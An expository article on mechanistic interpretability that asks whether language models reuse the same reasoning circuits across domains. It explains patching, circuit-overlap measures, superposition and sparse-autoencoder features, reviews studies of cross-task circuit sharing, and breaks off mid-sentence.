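# What Counts as the Same Circuit Under Superposition: Testing Whether Reasoning Is Reused Across Domains

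## The question of shared reasoning circuits, and why superposition complicates it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal activations as well as the outputs themselves. One open question in the field is how much a language model reuses the same mechanisms across tasks. For example, a model might check a step in a mathematical proof and, on another occasion, a line in a computer program. Both tasks require comparing the text with what should follow and judging whether it is correct, and the model could use the same mechanism for both or a separate one for each.

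Some evidence suggests that checking has a mechanism researchers can locate. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They could stop the model from verifying its own answers by intervening on as few as three attention heads (small parts of the network, explained below). This result comes from one narrow task, so it leaves open whether the same heads would matter for checking a line of code.

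Three hypotheses make different predictions about reinforcement learning, the kind of training that adjusts a model's weights using rewards for the correct answers it produces.

The *shared hypothesis* is that one mechanism performs a reasoning operation, such as checking, in several domains. If so, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone should also make a model better at checking programs, to the extent that it improves that mechanism.

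Under the *domain-gated hypothesis*, there is also one mechanism, but domain-specific signals control when the model uses it. Training on mathematics could strengthen the mechanism itself, which would improve performance on code whenever the code gate opened. Or the training could just make the mathematical gate open more readily, which would not improve performance on code.

Under the *parallel hypothesis*, each domain has its own mechanism for the same kind of operation. Training on mathematics would strengthen the mathematical mechanism. It would leave the mechanisms for other domains roughly unchanged, or damage them, because the update may change weights they share with the mathematical one.

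It is hard to decide between these hypotheses from test scores. According to *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helps with puzzles but often lowers coding performance. But in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training a model to pick the correct solution from several mathematical candidates also made it better at picking programs. Neither result is enough to identify a mechanism. A model can score lower on code because training changed the format of its answers, and it can fail to improve because the reward was noisy. Under the domain-gated hypothesis, the domains could also share a single mechanism and still show no transfer. So researchers look inside the model, which requires a way to describe its parts.

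### Residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; every component reads from it and adds its output back. At any layer, therefore,

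residual stream = token embedding + sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

Because this is a plain sum, we can isolate what a single component contributed and ask what would happen without it. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes three vectors from the stream vector x at each position: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. These have far fewer entries than x, often 64 or 128. The head takes the dot product of the query at the present position with the key at that position and each earlier one, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and normalises the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the product to the stream at the present position.

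The query and key determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrix determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A head could therefore reuse only the first part across domains. For example, it might attend from a claimed result back to the line that supports it in both proofs and programs, but carry over a number in one case and a variable's type in the other.

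An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) works at each position separately. It maps the stream vector x to a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function σ to each, and maps the result back. Its output is W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Roughly, heads route information and MLP blocks transform it.

### Finding a circuit, and comparing two

We can draw all this as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. A *circuit* is a small part of the graph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The nodes can be whole components, single neurons or still finer pieces, and this choice of *unit of analysis* will matter a good deal later.

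The best-known example is the circuit that continues a repeated sequence, predicting "B" after "A B … A". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It needs only two heads, neither of which could do this alone. A head in one layer copies information about the previous token into each position. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier A, and raises the probability of predicting that token again.

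To find such a circuit, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which overwrites a unit's contribution with zeros or with its average over a dataset to see what the model loses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that when a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations hold at once the facts that the sentence is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it asks for a location. Ablating a unit does damage if any one of these facts matters, so the damage doesn't identify which one.

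*Activation patching* is more selective. The experimenter

1. chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in";
2. runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations;
3. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the output of one component with the saved version;
4. measures how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every component of interest.

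A large shift means that the component carries information about the landmark. Components that deal only with the language of the sentence don't produce this shift, since the language was the same in both runs. To study checking, one would pair a valid proof step with the same step containing an error and keep everything else fixed. Copying activations from one run into the other is also called an *interchange intervention*, especially when the aim is to test what those activations encode.

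The direction of patching can also affect which components the search finds. Patching activations from the faulty step into the run on the valid one tests whether a component is necessary for the right verdict, while patching the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore that verdict. If either of two heads is enough for the task, spoiling one changes little, so a search that relies on the necessity test may miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real models contain such "backup" heads, which take over when the usual one fails. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned the search into an algorithm that begins at the output, tests each incoming edge by patching, and works backwards from the edges that matter. The algorithm saves labour, but the circuit it returns still depends on the prompts, the kind of replacement and the threshold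 for keeping an edge.

Suppose now that someone has one circuit for checking proofs and another for checking programs. The usual way to compare them is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of units the two circuits have in common divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the proof circuit has 10 heads, the program circuit has 8, and 6 heads are in both, then the circuits have 12 distinct heads in total and J = 6/12 = 0.5. Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones score 0. The measure is sensitive to size, so a circuit of 5 heads contained in one of 20 scores only 0.25. More importantly, the score depends only on which units the circuits contain, not on what those units do.

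### Superposition

That would be harmless if each unit had only one function, but the way networks store information gives us good reason to doubt that each one does.

Interpretability researchers often treat a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in activation space. The feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Superposition* is the use of such overlapping directions to store or compute more features than there are dimensions or neurons.

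*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, one of which had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

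In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0. This false signal is called *interference*. The network can filter it out by ignoring readings below some threshold. But if two features are active together and a silent one lies between them, their false signals add up to 0.62, which is easily mistaken for weak activity in the silent feature. If each feature is active one time in ten, independently, two such features are active together one time in a hundred, which is rare enough for the error to do little harm. If each were active half the time, it would happen in a quarter of cases. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. In a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than in a pentagon.

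The 2022 paper is the usual reference for superposition, although it acknowledges earlier speculation about the idea. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) credits the hypothesis to Olah and colleagues in 2020 and cites related work from 2018. It moves from storing features in superposition to computing with them.

If features outnumber neurons, most neurons must respond to several of them. A *polysemantic component* is a neuron, head or block that takes part in several unrelated functions. For example, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a polysemantic head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The head helps to copy digits and also to predict the strings of encoded characters at the end of some web addresses.

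How much of this is due to superposition in large models is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. It cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. A head with two jobs is misleading when comparing circuits, whatever the cause, but the cause does affect the remedy. If the jobs occupy different directions, one can hope to separate them.

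### What "both domains use head H" leaves open

Suppose that ablating some head H makes a model worse at checking both proofs and programs. H then belongs to both circuits and raises their Jaccard overlap. H may perform the same step of the check in both domains, as the shared hypothesis would predict. It may equally use some of its dimensions for one thing in proofs and others for something unrelated in programs, as the parallel hypothesis would predict in a crowded network. Or it may do something that nearly every task requires and that has no special connection with checking. Ablation gives the same result in all three cases. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablation can establish that a head is important but not which function it serves. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) similarly point out that two tasks that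 rely on different features in one head will still overlap at that head.

Known heads fall at various points along this range. Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues define by literal copying, also seem to contribute to much more abstract kinds of pattern completion, plausibly through the same operation. Copying digits and completing web addresses look like two different operations. A head in *Successor Heads* (2023) is harder to place because it promotes the next item in a series ("second" after "first") and also completes acronyms, and some phrases could continue either way.

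The opposite error is also possible, because two circuits with few units in common may still do the same thing. Superposition lets one computation spread over several components, and backup heads can stand in for one another. Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this happens in practice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the relation between circuits and interpretations as many-to-many, so comparing a single pair of circuits is not a well-defined test.

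A claim that two domains share a circuit therefore needs a criterion of sameness, and there are four serious candidates.

- **Same components:** two circuits are the same if they consist of the same attention heads and MLP blocks, with the same connections between them.
- **Same sparse features:** two circuits are the same if they run through the same sparse features, that is, directions active on few inputs, which researchers extract with an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder.
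- **Same subspace:** two circuits are the same if they use the same set of directions inside a component or layer, so that activations copied along those directions from one domain have the right effect in the other.
- **Same computation:** two circuits are the same if they carry out the same steps on the same kinds of intermediate result, whichever parts of the network do the work.

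## The view that the same circuit means the same attention heads and connections

Early comparisons of circuits across tasks used the component criterion, which is the simplest of the four and has considerable advantages.

Heads and MLP blocks are parts of the model's architecture, so any two research groups studying GPT-2 Small will identify the same 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. To work with sparse features, by contrast, researchers first have to train a second network to find them. Further training, such as reinforcement learning, changes the weights inside a head but not its place in the model, so researchers can compare the same head before and after. A head is also easy to ablate, since the experimenter only has to overwrite one output.

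The architecture also gives a reason to treat a head as a single unit. At each token position, a head computes one set of attention weights and uses it for everything it brings to that position. It therefore can't attend to one word for one purpose and to another word for a second purpose without mixing the two. Some heads also have roles that researchers recognise across many tasks, such as the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence. It would be hard to explain why researchers find such heads if the roles of heads changed completely from one task to the next.

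### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Induction heads are a small and very general mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave the first detailed evidence that a model reuses a larger one, by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium.

In the indirect-object task, the model reads a text such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to" and should continue with "Matthew". Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In the coloured-objects task, the model sees one solved example and then a new list, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of the pencil. The sentences have little in common, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidate words in the text and copy it.

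Merullo and colleagues found the two circuits with *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output and lets the change run through the rest of the model, so the experimenter can't tell whether the head affected the answer directly or through another head. In path patching, the experimenter lets the change reach only a chosen receiver and holds the other heads at their original values. The experimenter first finds the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those, and continues backwards through the model.

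For the indirect-object task this gave three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. *Inhibition heads* pick up this information and write a signal into the residual stream that marks the repeated name.
3. *Mover heads* copy whatever they attend to into the prediction. The signal changes their queries so that they attend less to "Robert", which leaves "Matthew" as the word they copy.

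There is also a *negative mover head*, which attends to the second "Robert" and makes that name less likely as the answer.

The coloured-objects circuit begins in the same way, by detecting that "pencil" occurs twice, and ends with largely the same mover heads. In the middle, three *content gatherer heads* take the place of the inhibition heads. They collect information about which object the question concerns and steer the mover heads towards the right answer, rather than away from a wrong one. When the researchers blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to random guessing among three colours. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.9%.

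When the 2% most important heads are kept at each stage of patching, the two circuits contain 32 different heads, of which 25 belong to both. This is the 78% overlap the paper is known for, and it is a Jaccard overlap as defined earlier. The other seven are the three inhibition heads, the negative mover head and the three content gatherers. The figure depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. They also checked two other tasks. The circuit for choosing a year later than a given one has 18 components, four of which are also in the coloured-objects circuit and three in the indirect-object circuit. The circuit for recalling a country's capital has 16 components, four of which are in both of those circuits. These are shares of a single circuit, and Jaccard scores would be lower. So 78% is well above what two arbitrary tasks in this model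 would give.

The researchers then tested whether the shared heads worked together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always answered the coloured-objects question with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so their signal did not help the model choose. If the account of the indirect-object circuit also held here, making these heads attend to the two wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours, just as they attend less to "Robert".

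They therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the changes in the mover heads. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong and the negative mover head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Nobody had altered the mover heads, yet their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads whose contributions grew most also tended to be the ones that path patching had already identified as mover heads (a rank correlation of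 0.69). We could predict all these results from the indirect-object circuit, but not from a list of shared heads alone.

### Continuing a sequence

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied much more closely related tasks, in which GPT-2 Small continues a series of numerals, number words or months. A typical prompt lists one person born in February, another in March and a third in April, then stops before the fourth month. They acknowledge that a model may use one component for unrelated purposes, and they looked for components that it shares across tasks because they perform the same function in each.

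Four heads mattered in all three tasks, and three of them have a role in the researchers' proposed mechanism: head 4.4 (layer 4, head 4) links adjacent members of a series, head 7.11 passes this information to the last position, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member and promotes its successor. Removing head 7.11 from the circuit reduced performance by 42% to 45% on each task. The losses varied more for head 4.4 (33% for numerals, 34% for number words and 73% for months) and for the fourth head, 0.1 (44%, 79% and 52%). Removing MLP 9, an MLP block, caused a loss of over 90%, more than removing any of the four heads.

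Lan and colleagues also found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta. When they ablated the heads in its sequence circuits, the model failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated randomly chosen sets of heads. This suggests that arithmetic depends on some of the same heads. But ablation doesn't show what those heads contribute to the calculation, a weakness described in the previous section.

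### Sharing nodes and sharing edges

The figures so far count nodes. A circuit also has edges, and two circuits can have the same nodes with different edges between them.

Suppose the circuits for checking proofs and programs both contain heads A and B in an early layer and heads C and D in a later one. In proofs, C reads from A and D reads from B. In programs, C reads from B and D reads from A. The node overlap is 1 and the edge overlap is 0. Someone who compared only the heads would report a single circuit, although the information takes a different route in each domain.

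Edges are much more numerous than nodes. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them, and patching each one separately is slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a faster approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which many later comparisons use. It starts from a pair of prompts, a *clean* one and a *corrupted* one that calls for a different answer. The importance of an edge is then estimated as

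change in the sender's output between the two prompts × average gradient of the loss at the receiver,

where the average is over several points on the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Roughly, this measures how much the sender's output changes and how sensitive the result is to changes at the receiver.

On nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, they found that nearly any two circuits had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. The circuits for three versions of the task of choosing a later number overlapped more, with at least 0.6 for nodes and about 0.4 for edges. The circuits for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and naming the country of a capital also shared many nodes (0.58), but their edge overlap was not unusually high.

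They also proposed a third comparison, *cross-task faithfulness*. Instead of counting shared parts, the experimenter asks how well the circuit found for one task can perform another. Take a circuit found for task B and test it on task A:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt x from task A, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and on its corrupted partner x̃, "The key on the cabinet".
2. Score each run with a measure m of the right answer, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" (a logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token).
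3. Run the clean prompt again. Leave the edges in B's circuit alone, and overwrite the activations on all other edges with those from the corrupted run. Call the resulting score m_B(x).
4. Calculate what fraction of the gap between the corrupted and the clean score has been recovered, and average over all the pairs.

In symbols,

F(A, B) = average of [m_B(x) − m(x̃)] / [m(x) − m(x̃)].

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −4 and the run with B's circuit scores 2, then F = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A value of 1 means B's circuit does as well on task A as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with a corrupted prompt. F can also fall outside this range.

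Overlap and faithfulness agree at the extremes but can diverge in between. In the categories and capitals example, the category circuit recovered 0.61 of the capital circuit's performance on the capital task, while the capital circuit recovered only 0.2 of the category circuit's performance on the category task. Jaccard overlap is symmetrical, so no single value could have predicted both results. Hanna and colleagues think the results differ because the category circuit is much larger, and a large circuit is more likely to include the components needed for another task.

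Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found a similar pattern in a small model they had trained to perform ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They defined a node as a single number in the output of an attention or MLP block, a much smaller unit than a head. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse than other circuits at performing one another's tasks.

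Those overlaps should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. The largest circuit contained 39% of all the nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.24. Most of the circuits were smaller and would overlap less by chance, but it's still hard to conclude much from an overlap of 0.25.

Their results also show how a faithfulness score can mislead. On a scale where 1 means the same output as the full model, the copying circuit scored 0.64 on swapping. But swapping leaves most of a string unchanged, and on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results, the copying circuit scored 0.01. A circuit for checking proofs could likewise seem to work on programs because it passes every line and most lines in the test are correct. To detect this, one would have to look at its score on the faulty lines.

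### Language and arithmetic in five models

None of these studies compared widely separated abilities in current models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) came closer in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, which covered ten tasks in five models. They asked whether circuits for formal tasks (grammar, word choice) were separate from circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits from the two groups shared few edges, but so did circuits for different grammatical tasks. Cross-task faithfulness did separate the groups, since circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.

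Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, followed this up with tasks that separate the ability from the words. They tested three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 500 pairs of prompts for each of ten tasks:

- calculating with digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and with number words ("two times one plus three");
- school word problems;
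- spelling out an expression in words without calculating it, and the reverse;
- finding the part of an expression to calculate first;
- finding the head word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence;
- matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category of a thing.

For each task they kept the highest-scoring 2.5% of edges. The table gives some of the resulting faithfulness values for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task they tested it on.

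| Circuit for | Digits | Number words | Spelling out | First term to calculate | Head word | Subject–verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Number words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| First term to calculate | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Head word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
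| Subject–verb | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The main finding is that the ability a task requires explains circuit similarity better than the task's vocabulary does. The circuit for calculating with number words recovers 0.61 on calculating with digits, as much as the digit circuit does, and the two circuits had one of the higher edge overlaps. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and spelling it out start from the same expression, but the digit circuit recovers only 0.40 on spelling out, compared with 0.98 for the spelling-out circuit.

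In the other direction, the spelling circuit recovers 0.48 on digits, or 80% of what the arithmetic circuit does. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a fixed quota of 2.5% gives the spelling task more edges than it needs. When they instead used the smallest circuits that recovered 0.85 on their own tasks, the spelling circuits transferred less well.

The two parsing tasks seemed the most likely to share a mechanism across language and arithmetic, because both require the model to work out how the parts of an expression group together. Transfer was low in both directions, at 0.14 and 0.18. By the component criterion, this favours the parallel hypothesis for parsing, while the results on digits and number words suggest a shared mechanism.

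Those two numbers make language and arithmetic look more separate than they are. Arithmetic circuits recover practically nothing on subject–verb agreement, but the agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on digits, 40% of what the digit circuit recovers. In Gemma-2-2B the same transfer is only 0.02, so the asymmetry may be limited to some models. The agreement circuit also does nearly as well as the digit circuit at finding the first term to calculate (0.31 against 0.36). This may be partly because the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer. When the researchers scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, the agreement circuit did worse on this task.

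Low edge overlap is also weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Two random sets containing 2.5% of the edges would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.013, so a score can be small and still far above chance. A few edges may also account for most of the effect in several tasks, in which case counting all edges equally understates what the tasks share. Kisako and colleagues raise this possibility and call their conclusion tentative. Their study is also indirect evidence about reasoning in mathematics and code, because none of the ten tasks involves code or checking someone else's work.

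### When one head does two jobs

The main objection to the component criterion comes from superposition. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can overlap at a head while relying on different features in it. Counting shared edges instead of shared nodes helps only a little, because an edge carries the sender's whole output, and the receiver may use one part of it in proofs and another in programs.

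Cross-task faithfulness doesn't remove the difficulty either. The experimenter transfers only a list of edges from task B to task A, and the activations on those edges all come from task A prompts. Suppose again that head H does unrelated things in proofs and programs, and is on both lists. When someone tests the program circuit on a proof, H stays intact and does its usual job for proofs, and the score is high. A high score is therefore compatible with the parallel hypothesis if the two mechanisms use the same components.

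Defenders of the criterion can reply that the good studies did not rely on membership alone. Merullo and colleagues found that in both tasks the shared mover heads attend to candidate answers, and the more they attend to a word, the more they promote it. The intervention on the inhibition heads then affected the mover heads as expected from the other task. Lan and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order. Head 4.4 linked the months but not the numerals, as expected if its role is to detect consecutive members of a series. A head with two unrelated functions would be unlikely to pass tests like these.

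I think this reply works for the heads in question, but it changes the criterion from using the same head to having matching attention patterns and effects. The shared head is just where the researchers began to look. In the same study by Merullo and colleagues, the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family. Yet four of XL's ten most important heads for the indirect-object task act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth is a negative mover head on both. Someone who requires the same components would have to conclude that the mechanism is largely shared in GPT-2 Medium and separate in GPT-2 XL, though much the same kinds of head seem to be involved.

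Matching roles can also be weak evidence that two tasks share reasoning. Three induction heads appear in the circuits for indirect objects, coloured objects and later years, and they do the same pattern matching in each, but it would be odd to infer that comparing years and finding an indirect object are the same reasoning operation. To support a claim about checking, the shared part would have to compare a step with what should follow, not just fetch the earlier line.

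The reply is weakest for MLP blocks, which have no attention pattern to compare. In the sequence tasks, the most important shared component was MLP 9. Lan and colleagues examined the model's provisional prediction after each layer and found that, on most prompts of all three kinds, MLP 9 changed it from the last member of the series to the next one. MLP 9 therefore has the same effect in each task, but it contains thousands of neurons and could use one group to turn "February" into "March" and another to turn "2" into "3".

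## The view that the same circuit means the same sparse features

The component criterion cannot show whether MLP 9 in GPT-2 Small uses one mechanism or two to advance months and numerals. Examining single neurons would not show this either, since neurons can be polysemantic too.

Supporters of the feature criterion therefore stop counting the parts that the architecture provides and count sparse features (directions active on few inputs) instead.

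The toy network with the pentagon shows why this view is attractive. A researcher who compared its dimensions would find that all five features used the same two units, but the network represented the features and used the dimensions only to store them. If the heads and MLP blocks of a language model are polysemantic in the same way, features are the closest thing we have to the quantities the model computes with. Researchers can also read the passages on which a feature is active to judge what two domains share, and they can ablate one feature while leaving the rest of its component in place.

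### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody knows the right directions in advance. The usual way to estimate them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. It works as follows:

1. Take an activation vector x, such as the residual stream after layer 12.
2. The encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z usually has many more entries than x.
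3. On any one input, most entries of z are zero. This is the sparse code.
4. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, where each d_i is a direction of length 1.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity in the code. Each entry of z is one sparse feature, which many papers call a *latent*. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction d_i determines what it adds to the reconstruction. TopK SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping only the k largest entries. The SAE in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), for example, keeps 13 out of 256. Dictionaries for larger models often have tens of thousands of features.

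Theory gives some reason to expect the method to work. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a theorem for activations that are sparse combinations of a fixed set of nearly perpendicular directions, plus a little noise. With enough data, SAE training recovers those directions, except for their order and length. The theorem does not show that a language model's activations meet these conditions.

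A *transcoder* has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its loss compares the prediction with MLP(x) instead of x. Unlike an SAE, which describes a vector, a transcoder approximates the block's computation and can replace the block. A transcoder for MLP 9 might have one feature that promotes the next item in any series, or separate features for months and numerals.

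### From features to circuits

To build a *feature circuit*, researchers insert SAEs at several points in the model and treat each feature as a node. They estimate the importance of nodes and edges by patching, or with the gradient approximation described earlier for connections between heads. The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the graph as an error node, since the circuit would otherwise omit it.

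An *attribution graph* traces the features behind a model's output on a single prompt. Transcoders take the place of the MLP blocks, and the experimenter holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The path from one feature to the next is then linear, and we can calculate how much an earlier feature i contributes to a later feature j at the same position:

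contribution = z_i × (e_j · d_i),

where e_j is the row of encoder weights for feature j. If the information travels through an attention head, one first applies the head's value and output matrices to d_i and multiplies by the attention weight.

Suppose a checking feature needs a total input above 1 to become active. A "suspicious step" feature contributes 0.5 and a "this is a proof" feature contributes 0.8, so they activate it only together. Under the domain-gated hypothesis, an attribution graph would show this pattern, which a list of shared heads would not reveal. But because the graph holds attention weights fixed, it doesn't explain why a head attended to one line and not another, which may be a large part of checking.

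To show that mathematics and code share a checking feature, we need to find a feature that is active in both and show that removing it makes the model miss errors in both. Removing it should also do more damage than removing other equally active features. If the parallel hypothesis is right, we should instead find different checking features in the two domains, and removing either one should mainly affect its own domain.

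### Reflection and backtracking outside mathematics

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the closest tests of this kind, though without code. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They collected its answers to 500 problems from the MATH dataset, split the answers into steps, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activation at the end of each step. GPT-5 then labelled the steps as reflection (re-examining an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other.

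The researchers discarded features that were strongly active for more than one behaviour and averaged the decoder directions of the remaining reflection features into a single vector w. To suppress reflection, they removed the part of the activation h that lay along this vector:

h′ = h − w(w · h).

To amplify reflection, they added the same amount instead. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the model wrote 90.5 reflection steps without intervention, 58.6 under the strongest suppression and 166.9 under the strongest amplification.

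They then used vectors from the same mathematical SAE on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and KnowLogic (commonsense logic problems). The table gives the number of steps of each kind.

| Intervention | Reflection, GPQA | Reflection, KnowLogic | Backtracking, GPQA | Backtracking, KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.23 | 35.56 | 11.83 | 5.42 |
| Amplify the behaviour's own vector | 62.77 | 51.00 | 20.31 | 9.38 |
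| Suppress the behaviour's own vector | 45.42 | 25.99 | 6.47 | 2.33 |
| Steer with a "confidence" vector | 37.25 | 20.04 | 6.91 | 3.51 |

Directions learned from mathematics clearly have an effect outside mathematics, but it is less clear that they belong to a shared mechanism for checking. The intervention came after the model's last layer, on the last token of a step, so it could directly affect only the choice of the next word. The vector may simply make the next sentence more likely to begin with "Wait", which would then prompt the model to reflect using whatever mechanism it has for that subject.

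The last row is a further reason for doubt. The researchers found the confidence vector by looking for features that make the model more certain of its next word, rather than features for reflection. Yet it reduced reflection more than the reflection vector did on both benchmarks. Features that aren't specific to reflection can therefore change how often a model reflects, and we can't tell from the number of reflection steps whether the model caught more errors.

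*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also uses GPQA as its test outside the original domain, for features meant to control backtracking and verification. Neither study includes a test on programs.

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did include code, but they trained separate dictionaries on mathematics and on programs. Documentation and syntax accounted for over 45% of the features they observed in code, while the mathematical features related more to calculation. This difference is only weak support for the parallel hypothesis, because two dictionaries trained on different text would probably contain different features even if the model had a single checking mechanism, and the researchers didn't match features between the two.

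They also compared solutions within mathematics. In one example, changing the features shared by several steps altered wording and sentence structure. In another, swapping the features unique to each step changed the order of operations or the direction of the reasoning. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the features two passages share may matter least to the reasoning.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used better controls but simpler tasks. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, four tasks that depend on examples in the prompt: copying a sequence, matching trigger words to labels, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words. Using three kinds of SAE trained on the same layer, they selected features for each task that were active on at least 90% of examples and passed a consistency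 test across prompts.

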